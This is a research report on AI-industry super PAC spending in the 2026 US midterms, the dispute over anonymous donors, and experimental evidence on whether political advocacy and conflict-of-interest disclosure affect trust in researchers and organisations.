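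The industry's most expensive loss in the general election seems to fit this explanation. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

But Republicans lost almost everywhere. The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* counts nine Senate seats lost by Republicans and at least 260 House seats won by Democrats. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the cost of living and a war with Iran had also angered voters. Flint lost in November, even though Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described his seat as reliably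 Republican.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The two networks wanted opposite things, so if voters there had chosen mainly on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. The national swing explains why both groups did badly in those races, and anger at AI may have added to that swing, because Trump's party had promoted data centres and opposed regulation.

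In Los Angeles, Representative Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had supported, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Both are Democrats, so a swing between parties can't explain the result. Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Gomez and spent $300,000 supporting Gonzales-Torres. This is the best evidence that a link to the AI industry hurt a candidate, although many voters may simply have wanted someone further to the left.

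Guardrails Alliance also commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But most voters probably didn't know about such backing. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Both networks paid for some ads that praised Trump and others that attacked him, depending on the audience.

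The money may have had little effect in November, partly because the networks spent so little of it on the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by then, and Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million. Elon Musk, by comparison, spent more than $445 million over the whole cycle, and many of the candidates he supported lost. Fairshake spent $64 million on its second attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won.

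### The dispute over anonymous donors

Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, but as a 501(c)(4) it can pass money to super PACs without naming its donors. Transformer called this ironic when the transfers totalled $5.5 million.

The sum later grew more than fourfold, to $24.3 million, according to Koltai's figures from federal filings. Of that, $15.4 million went to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC. If the group kept to the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of this money came from the company, so voters don't know who provided most or all of it.

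Even Anthropic's role was unclear for months. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither the company nor the group had disclosed the restriction on the first $20 million, although many newspapers had assumed the money would pay for campaigning. Anthropic revealed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions from government contractors. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed it had more money for elections than it did.

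Anthropic's money could still help with elections indirectly. Many groups assume that a 501(c)(4) can devote just under half of its spending to campaigning, so one that spends $60 million could put just under $30 million into elections. If it received another $40 million and spent all of it on public education, its total spending would rise to $100 million and its limit for elections to just under $50 million.

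Public First Action would not discuss its donors. Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". He is right about American politics generally, as OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, counted more than $1 billion of dark money in the 2024 elections. Transformer accepts that secrecy about a dangerous AI model could do a different kind of harm from secrecy about a campaign donor. Donors may also have wanted to avoid attention because of the political campaign against effective altruism.

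These arguments show that the practice is common and legal, but not that it is consistent with the group's message. Public First Action tells voters not to take AI companies at their word, yet asks them to trust advertisements funded by people it won't name. Among the AI groups Transformer examined, it was the only 501(c)(4) passing money to super PACs.

Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs, which made it more open about where its campaign money came from, but it was less open in other ways. It funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which doesn't name its donors, though that group isn't its main tool for elections. Through a separate entity, it also took $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI company that is barred from spending money on elections because it is a government contractor.

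Leading the Future has also faced a formal complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses Think Big and American Mission of paying shell companies to conceal which consultants and advertisers they used. Think Big reported $21.3 million in payments to one Delaware company, and American Mission $17.4 million to another. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Federal Election Commission hasn't had enough members to act on the complaint.

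Disclosure cost Leading the Future $25 million, because OpenAI's employees knew Brockman was a donor and could put pressure on him. The donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million are not publicly named, so nobody can pressure them in the same way. This gives the group a practical reason to keep their names private, and it is also why its critics want them published.

Some critics see little difference between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's gifts and those of Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as a single industry effort, worth more than $180 million, to shape its own regulation. Public First could answer that Anthropic is asking for stricter rules. But a voter who doesn't know Public First's other donors can't check how far it depends on Anthropic.

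### What the winners have said and done

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members haven't voted on anything yet. Foushee has promised to regulate AI chatbots and demand federal standards for transparency and accountability. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, wants the new Democratic majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey has threatened technology executives with many subpoenas.

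Leading the Future can't rely on all the winning candidates it supported. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, has called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 worth of support, has concerns about AI but is closer to the network's position, stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

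It may not need all of them, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats before losing nine, which would leave them with 44. Even if every other senator supported an AI safety bill, it would need at least four Republican votes and then the president's signature. Public First's losses among Republicans could therefore hurt it more than its overall record suggests.

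The Democratic Party has already responded to outside spending in its primaries. Under a rule announced in November, its 2028 presidential candidates can take part in official debates only if they pledge to denounce advertisements that super PACs and 501(c)(4)s buy to support a candidate in the primary or attack a rival. The rule would therefore apply to Public First as well as Leading the Future. It can't stop either group from buying the advertisements, and Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

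## Does open advocacy cost researchers their credibility?

Several AI researchers gave money to super PACs in the 2026 elections, and others have signed open letters or testified to legislators. Such advocacy could make people doubt these researchers' findings. Most of the evidence on this comes from other fields, especially climate science, where scientists have argued about the question for years.

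Supporters of neutrality argue that people believe scientists because scientists seem not to take sides. In 2013 Tamsin Edwards, a climate scientist at the University of Bristol, argued that climate scientists must not advocate particular policies because doing so had damaged trust in the science. A reply in Common Dreams (2013) objected that Edwards gave no evidence of such damage, only links to online conversations among a small group of professionals. Epoch AI refuses to recommend policies for similar reasons.

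Defenders of advocacy reply that if scientists don't speak up, others will. A post from Massey University argues that interest groups have already taken scientists' place, sometimes without evidence for the policies they want. RealClimate's *Science is not value free* (2024) adds that scientists can't help caring about their results; a doctor working on a vaccine, for example, wants it to work. It recommends being open about those values instead of claiming to have none.

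Researchers can also take part in policy without campaigning. Roger Pielke Jr., in a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), distinguishes advocates, who demand what they want, from "science arbiters", such as experts on vaccine review committees. An AI researcher who tells a legislator how many companies a bill would cover acts as an arbiter, but becomes an advocate by asking for the legislator's vote.

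### What the public says it wants

Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out of policy. The split was largely partisan, with 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans in favour of an active role. Pew questioned 9,593 adults, according to SSTI, so chance can't explain the gap between the parties.

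People elsewhere seem more accepting of advocacy by scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found that only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate specific policies. But the other 77% may include people with no firm view, whereas Pew asked Americans to choose between two roles, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks.

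The parties also differ in how much they trust scientists. In a Pew survey from October 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). The Republican figure was 85% in April 2020 and fell by 22 points over the next 20 months, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The surveys don't show whether scientists' advocacy caused any of that fall. The public as a whole still trusts scientists far more than business leaders or elected officials.

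### Stating a risk and backing a policy

People's reactions to a particular scientist may not match what they say about scientists in general. In a 2014 study, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview.

Wilson's post came in six versions, which Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes as a scale from plain fact to specific demands. The plainest version noted that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million. In others, Wilson discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, urged action without saying what kind, or called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. None of these noticeably lowered his credibility compared with the plain fact. Only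 a call for more nuclear power plants did, and only slightly. Trust in scientists as a group hardly changed.

The experiment is good evidence against a large loss of credibility but not against a small one. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235 people, or about 206 for each post if the researchers divided them evenly. A simple comparison of two groups that size would miss a real drop of 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) about half the time.

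The posts were also mild. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, a co-author's account in The Conversation, says that participants never saw the interview and rated every version as more scientific than political. Eos notes that the researchers didn't test rallies, opinion articles or statements by institutions, which are what AI safety organisations mostly produce. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed it but warned colleagues not to treat it as a "green light".

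The nuclear result suggests that people object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. Some of the same researchers tested this in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), with 2,453 people and four subjects: flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. An invented scientist either gave only information or also proposed a solution, which was either uncontroversial or controversial. Proposing a solution sometimes made the scientist more credible. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data without changing that conclusion.

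In the corrected results, a controversial proposal about flu lowered credibility by 0.38 on the study's scale, while an uncontroversial one raised it by 0.22. But a controversial proposal about severe weather raised credibility by 0.26, and one about climate change made almost no difference (−0.01). Credibility also depended on whether participants thought the scientist wanted to serve the public or to persuade it.

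If the same is true of AI, a researcher would risk little credibility by calling for companies to report serious incidents, but more by calling for a ban on superintelligence. The flu result also means researchers can't assume a divisive proposal is safe just because its subject is uncontroversial.

Researchers may seem to take sides even when they recommend nothing. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* tested whether a scientist who described the risks of climate change would seem more liberal, and one who described the risks of marijuana more conservative, than one who discussed flu or the weather. The topic affected how people saw the scientist's politics and credibility.

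### Backing a candidate or a party

Endorsing a politician is much riskier. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In summer 2021, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups then answered questions about *Nature* and about scientists in general.

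| Effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four losses among Trump supporters were statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters was. The endorsement widened the gap between the two groups' ratings of how well informed *Nature* was from 0.39 to 1.35 standard deviations.

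The distrust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement did not detectably change participants' views of which candidate would handle the pandemic better, so the journal risked its reputation for little visible political gain.

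The cost depends on the audience. By Zhang's estimates, the endorsement would raise average trust in *Nature*'s expertise only if fewer than about one in nine people in the audience supported Trump. If 40% did, average trust would fall by about 0.28 standard deviations. A research group that briefs both parties in Congress has a much more politically mixed audience than the one in which the endorsement would raise trust.

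Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been certain that *Nature* had made one. An organisation known for its neutrality may therefore lose the most trust by making an endorsement. Trust in scientists generally also fell, though by less, so one group's endorsement might hurt others that stayed out of politics. Zhang warns that this may apply mainly to famous journals. The experiment measured reactions straight after people read the message, so it doesn't show how long they lasted.

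Scientists can lose credibility by showing their politics, even if they endorse no one. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, studied nearly 98,000 US academics on Twitter. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of them took a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other American users. They then asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional scientists whose profiles included posts based on real posts.

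| Scientist's posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A repeat with 2,000 other people gave the same main results. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally but distrusted Republican-leaning ones. Republican respondents preferred moderately Republican scientists and penalised Democratic-leaning ones more than strongly Republican ones. These percentages may exaggerate what happens in practice, because people who rate strangers from short profiles have little besides politics to go on, while a legislator's aide who has relied on a researcher for years knows much more about that researcher.

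Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists, who could affect whether AI safety groups get coverage. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include the Republicans' opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because most of the journalists were liberal. Conservative journalists had the opposite bias.

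In another experiment with economists' profiles, sharing research on a politically charged subject reduced an economist's credibility among Republicans when the findings conflicted with their views. The loss was greater when there was also a sign that the economist was left-wing. So researchers can lose trust just by reporting a finding that their audience associates with the other party.

This may help to reconcile the small effects in Kotcher's experiment with the large ones in Zhang's. Zhang argues that the effects differ because asking for a policy is milder advocacy than telling people how to vote. But climate change was already a partisan subject in 2014, and conservatives found Dave Wilson less credible whichever post they read, so they may have had little trust to lose. AI researchers could lose more by taking sides if their audience doesn't yet associate them with a party.

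Researchers may still be too cautious. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger penalty than the experiments found, and many hesitated to share political views online. They expected giving opinions to bring a small net benefit to their reputations within their own field and mild harm outside it. In *Risks of Academics' Political Engagement on Social Media*, Alabrese accepts that staying apolitical protects trust but can keep scientific information out of public debate.

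### How officials judge the source

Officials may discount an organisation's research even if the organisation has said nothing political. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, tested this on 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments. The analysts rated the credibility of summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. For many analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names but left the text unchanged.

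Doberstein describes the results from the first province, British Columbia, in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* One summary came from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank. When it was attributed to University of Toronto academics instead, the odds of a better rating nearly quadrupled. If 20% of analysts would have given the summary a high rating under its real name, about 50% would have done so under the academics' name.

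The effect worked in reverse too. When a paper by University of Toronto economists carried the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-wing think tank, its odds of a better rating fell by 68%. That would reduce an 80% chance of a better rating to about 56%. Overall, analysts trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) confirmed the pattern in the other three provinces and found that sources with a more ideological reputation were much less credible.

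These experiments don't isolate the effect of advocacy, because an organisation's name also brings to mind its politics, its past work and whether its staff are academics. An AI safety think tank without an obvious ideology might lose less credibility than the Fraser Institute did. But the results suggest that publishing with university researchers would help, and that a group with "action" or "campaign" in its name may find it harder to get officials to judge its research on the content. The analysts rated summaries in a survey, so the experiments don't show how often analysts leave good research out of real briefings because they distrust its source.

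### What about AI safety researchers?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether advocacy makes audiences trust AI safety researchers or organisations less. The closest studies test how people respond to messages about AI, not whether they trust the people delivering them. In a 2026 trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults, reading about human extinction did less to make people willing to act than reading about any of the other AI harms in the trial. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the US, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

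The climate experiments may be a poor guide to AI because the researchers' interests differ. A climate scientist who wants limits on coal plants rarely works for a coal company, but many AI safety researchers work or have worked for the companies that build the models. Some of the politicians ControlAI briefed suspected company heads of exaggerating AI's dangers to promote their products. But an audience might find a researcher more credible for supporting rules that would hurt their own employer.

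Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether advocacy reduces credibility by repeating Kotcher's design with a fictional AI scientist who, depending on the version, describes a risk, backs incident reporting, calls for a ban on superintelligence or endorses a candidate. Each version would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in credibility of 0.2 standard deviations, so six versions would need about 2,350. Comparing Democrats with Republicans would take at least twice as many.

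### Has AI regulation become a party issue?

Support for AI rules in general is too high to come from one party. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted the government to have rules for AI safety and data security, even if the rules slowed the technology down. If 45% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, about 56% of that group would have to support the rules for the total to reach 80%, even if everyone else supported them.

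The same calculation is less informative for data centres. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. That could be true even if only a third of Republicans were opposed, and opposing a local building project isn't the same as wanting safety tests for AI models.

Politicians haven't divided neatly along party lines either. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors. In June 2026 both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies. But agreement on children or profits may not extend to licensing advanced models, and broad poll questions don't test whether people would support a particular bill once they knew its cost and which party leaders backed it. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by 22 points in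 under two years, so public opinion on AI could also divide quickly once leaders take opposing sides.

Lobbying by non-profits might contribute to such a split. *Interest group lobbying and partisan polarization in the United States* (2021) compared votes on individual bills in Congress and three state legislatures. The more non-profit groups had lobbied on a bill, the more the vote divided along party lines. This held after accounting for the bill's content, its prominence and the majority party's control of the agenda.

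That doesn't prove the lobbying caused the division. Groups may choose to lobby on bills they expect to be divisive, and a measure of prominence can't capture everything a lobbyist knows about a coming fight. If lobbying does contribute, it might do so through the groups' own alliances. Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, discusses Jesse Crosson's finding that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to support their party's wider coalition. Grossmann notes that this has historically not been the most effective way to change policy.

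An AI safety group could face this pressure if its allies asked it to sign a letter about immigration or taxes. Signing might please Democratic offices it already works with. But an AI safety bill would need some Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Republican offices react anything like the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment, signing would make them less likely to believe the group's AI research.

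## Does disclosing finances and decisions raise trust?

An organisation whose politics make people doubt its research can try to win their trust by publishing its accounts, naming its funders, explaining its decisions, admitting its mistakes, or declaring a conflict of interest in a particular piece of work. Charities that publish more about themselves tend to raise more money, though this is partly because they are better run. Admitting mistakes has mixed results. Declaring a conflict often makes people trust the work less, and can make an adviser's advice more biased.

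### Donations

Much of the evidence on donations comes from US charities that earned a Seal of Transparency, a badge for posting information about themselves on GuideStar, a database that the non-profit Candid now runs. Harris and Neely (2021) studied more than 14,000 non-profits in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*. Those with a seal received 53% more in contributions the following year than those without, according to The NonProfit Times' *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that moving up a level, such as from bronze to silver, was associated with a 26% increase.

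But Harris and Neely also found that charities with stronger governance, better performance and more professional staff tended to disclose more. Those qualities can attract donations regardless of disclosure. Suppose donors never look at seals, well-run charities raise $1 million a year and badly run ones raise $500,000. If 80% of the charities with a seal are well run, compared with 20% of the others, charities with a seal will raise $900,000 on average and the rest $600,000, a gap of 50% that the seal did nothing to cause. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a charity's size, but not for a talented director who both improves the accounts and wins over donors.

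A bigger sample doesn't solve this problem. Sato (2025), in *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits*, reports a 62% difference for charities with a seal. The white paper behind that figure, *Do nonprofits with a Candid Seal of Transparency raise more funds?*, covers 148,786 charities. Candid published Sato's article on its website. It also issues the seal, so it benefits if charities value it.

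Haque (2026), in *Do Nonprofit Ratings Help Donors Make Better Decisions?*, used five years of GuideStar data and estimated that having any seal raised donations by only about 7%. Charities with a platinum seal, the highest level, received 34% more than unrated ones. Donors didn't penalise charities that held a seal but performed poorly, so they seem to reward the seal whatever the disclosed documents show. This is a problem for the costly-signal argument for openness, which depends on someone reading the documents and punishing a badly run group for what they contain.

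Donors seem to take even less notice of watchdogs that grade charities. *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) found that donors responded little when a charity's rating changed. One likely reason is that few donors check the ratings. *Nonprofit Watchdogs* (Cnaan, Jones and colleagues, 2011) found that 77.6% of donors didn't consult watchdog websites, and that those who did tended to give large sums or be involved in advocacy.

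AI safety organisations rely heavily on large donors, so their supporters may be more likely than most to check the finances. But a foundation considering a $1 million grant can ask to see the accounts. Publishing the accounts probably matters more to smaller donors and to people who will never give, such as journalists and legislators' staff.

Experiments avoid the problem that better-run charities disclose more. *The Effects of Nonprofit Reputation on Charitable Giving* (2019) varied a charity's financial efficiency, media visibility and accreditation, and found that all three affected giving. *Do reputational signals matter for nonprofit organizations?* (Shahid, Becker and Kundi, 2022) also concluded that signals of a good reputation increase trust and donations. However, researchers show participants the accreditation, whereas most real donors would have to look for it.

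### Decisions and mistakes

Admitting a failure might make a group look honest, incompetent or both. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on disclosure, cites research in which company managers who warned of disappointing earnings became more credible, at least in the short term.

Fraud may be harder to make up for. Erica Harris told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a charity can limit the fall in donations after a fraud by disclosing it before others report it. *Does voluntary disclosure matter when organizations violate stakeholder trust?* tested this idea in three experiments, the largest with 2,371 people, and found that voluntarily disclosing a scandal did little to protect people's willingness to donate. Candour afterwards can't undo the dishonesty that a fraud reveals, whereas an earnings warning reveals only a disappointing result. An AI safety group that reports a failed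 research project is more like the manager who warns of poor earnings than the charity that committed fraud.

Funders sometimes disclose decisions that affect a group's independence. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, published details of a £4 million grant over three years to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including AI. It also promised to match up to £3 million of the think tank's fundraising. If the think tank raised £3 million elsewhere, 70% of the resulting £10 million would come from one funder. Anyone can calculate this share from the funder's website, regardless of what the think tank publishes.

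### How readers react to a conflict of interest

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans and found that a conflict of interest lowered trust in an economics paper's conclusions by 30% on average. They counted financial, professional and ideological stakes as conflicts. By that definition, AI researchers who campaign for a licensing law have a conflict when studying whether licensing works, even if they receive no company money.

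The effect of a conflict of interest on trust depends heavily on its details. Chicago Booth Review's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research* reports that trust fell by about half when the organisation supplying the data had the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the supplier had waived that right. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for access to their models could therefore gain trust by publishing the terms of that access, if the companies have no right to review its findings.

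Studies of how doctors react to disclosed conflicts of interest have had mixed results. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians a description of an invented antidepressant study. Clinicians who read that the lead researcher had several conflicts of interest rated the study 31% less credible than those who read that there were none. But Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence of a large effect on French family doctors' confidence in drug trials. The results may differ because a line about funding at the end of an abstract is easier to miss than several conflicts in a short description.

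Patients may even take disclosure as a good sign. *'You feel like you've been duped'* describes an American study of letters telling patients about their doctors' conflicts of interest. The letters did not change trust overall, but about a fifth of the patients who remembered the letters three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

If a conflict has biased the research, readers ought to trust it less, so a fall in trust can mean that disclosure is working. The fall still harms the organisation that discloses. Secrecy also does harm, some of it to other researchers. Only 2% of the economists surveyed by the researchers behind the 30% estimate thought their peers disclosed conflicts adequately, according to the researchers' summary on the economics website ProMarket. Readers who can't tell which papers have conflicts may trust all of them less, including the independent ones.

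### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30.

The researchers assigned each student to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw a jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, then guessed its value, earning up to $5 for accuracy. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew its value was between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value, which the researchers passed to an estimator.

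Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In about half of the sessions with a conflict, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid. The remaining sessions had no such note.

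| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no warning | Adviser paid for high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

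When the estimators were warned about their advisers' conflict of interest, the advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The estimators became more sceptical, but they allowed for only about two-thirds of that increase, so their guesses rose by $1.33. Their errors grew and they earned less, although the warning was meant to protect them.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. They may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it, which he calls strategic exaggeration. Or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

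The increases in the advisers' suggestions and the estimators' errors were statistically significant, but the fall in the estimators' earnings narrowly missed significance. The students tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average. An inflated suggestion could therefore be closer to the true value by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away.

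A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so a dishonest adviser risked losing the estimator's trust. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, while conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

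### What later experiments found

In 2019 Sunita Sah, who had worked with Cain and Loewenstein, repeated the house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers with a conflict of interest again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose it. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people estimating prices guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

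Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would get a prize only if the participant picked the worse roll. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of participants followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Participants trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but they felt that rejecting it would be like accusing the adviser.

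This pressure eased when someone else revealed the conflict secretly, when participants chose in private and when they had time to think. An aide who reads about a lobbyist's funding alone before a meeting should therefore find it easier to reject the lobbyist's advice than one who first hears about the funding from the lobbyist during it.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser had lied. Cain is defending his own work, but the objection applies to much of AI safety. If a group exaggerates the chance of a catastrophe, it may take many years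 for anyone to find out, and even then nobody can tell from one outcome whether a 10% estimate was too high.

People discounted biased advice more effectively when they also heard from an unbiased adviser. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if participants knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, the biased advice was clearly biased, and they received both sets of advice together. A congressional hearing with an AI company's lobbyist and an independent researcher on the same panel could meet some of these conditions, but two separate private meetings would not.

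The main benefit of disclosure may be that it changes the behaviour of those who must disclose. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers avoided conflicts of interest when they had to disclose them. Research on health and safety warnings similarly found that where disclosure helped, it was more often because the disclosing organisations had changed their behaviour than because the public had. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, so it has no such payments to explain. Declining a conflicted donation may therefore do more for an organisation's credibility than accepting it and publishing the amount.

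### How think-tank ratings work

Several projects grade think tanks on how much they reveal about their funders. Transparify, which began in 2013, rated each think tank from zero to five stars based on its website. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2016?* (2016) explains that five stars required a list of all donors, with the amounts they gave and the projects they paid for. A think tank could get four stars by sorting every donor above $5,000 into at least four funding ranges, with no more than 15% anonymous. It got zero stars if it published nothing relevant or up to date.

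The Quincy Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, runs a similar tracker, and its *Big Ideas and Big Money* explains the scoring. A think tank gets one star for publishing a donor list, one for updating it every year and one if the list has no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more. It gets two more for giving exact amounts, or one for grouping them into at least four ranges. The institute gives itself four stars.

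In Britain, Who Funds You? grades organisations from A to E on funding transparency. In October 2026 it agreed to add an E* for those that appear to have deliberately hidden their funding. It compares disclosures with public records where it can, but acknowledges it can't check them extensively.

All three projects grade think tanks on how open they are about their income, not about their decisions, so even a top score doesn't show what a think tank does when a funder dislikes its results.

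### Did the ratings change anything?

Think tanks became more open while Transparify was rating them. Of the 169 it assessed in 2013, 25 had four or five stars. By 2016, 67 did.

Transparify's ratings alone probably didn't make think tanks more transparent. In 2015 and 2016 Transparify concentrated on Britain, where it contacted think tanks directly, and the number with at least four stars rose from four to 15 out of 25 in a year. Chatham House got four stars, and its *Financial transparency ranking* describes a new funding section on the institute's website as one of its steps towards openness. In the Americas outside the United States, where Transparify did less of this outreach, scores barely improved over four years.

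CMI's *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, an account of the lessons from the Transparify project, reports that few think tanks became more transparent without direct contact or prominent coverage in the national press. Transparify had expected a bad score and the promise of another rating a year later to be enough. The think tanks cared most about how they compared with others in their own country.

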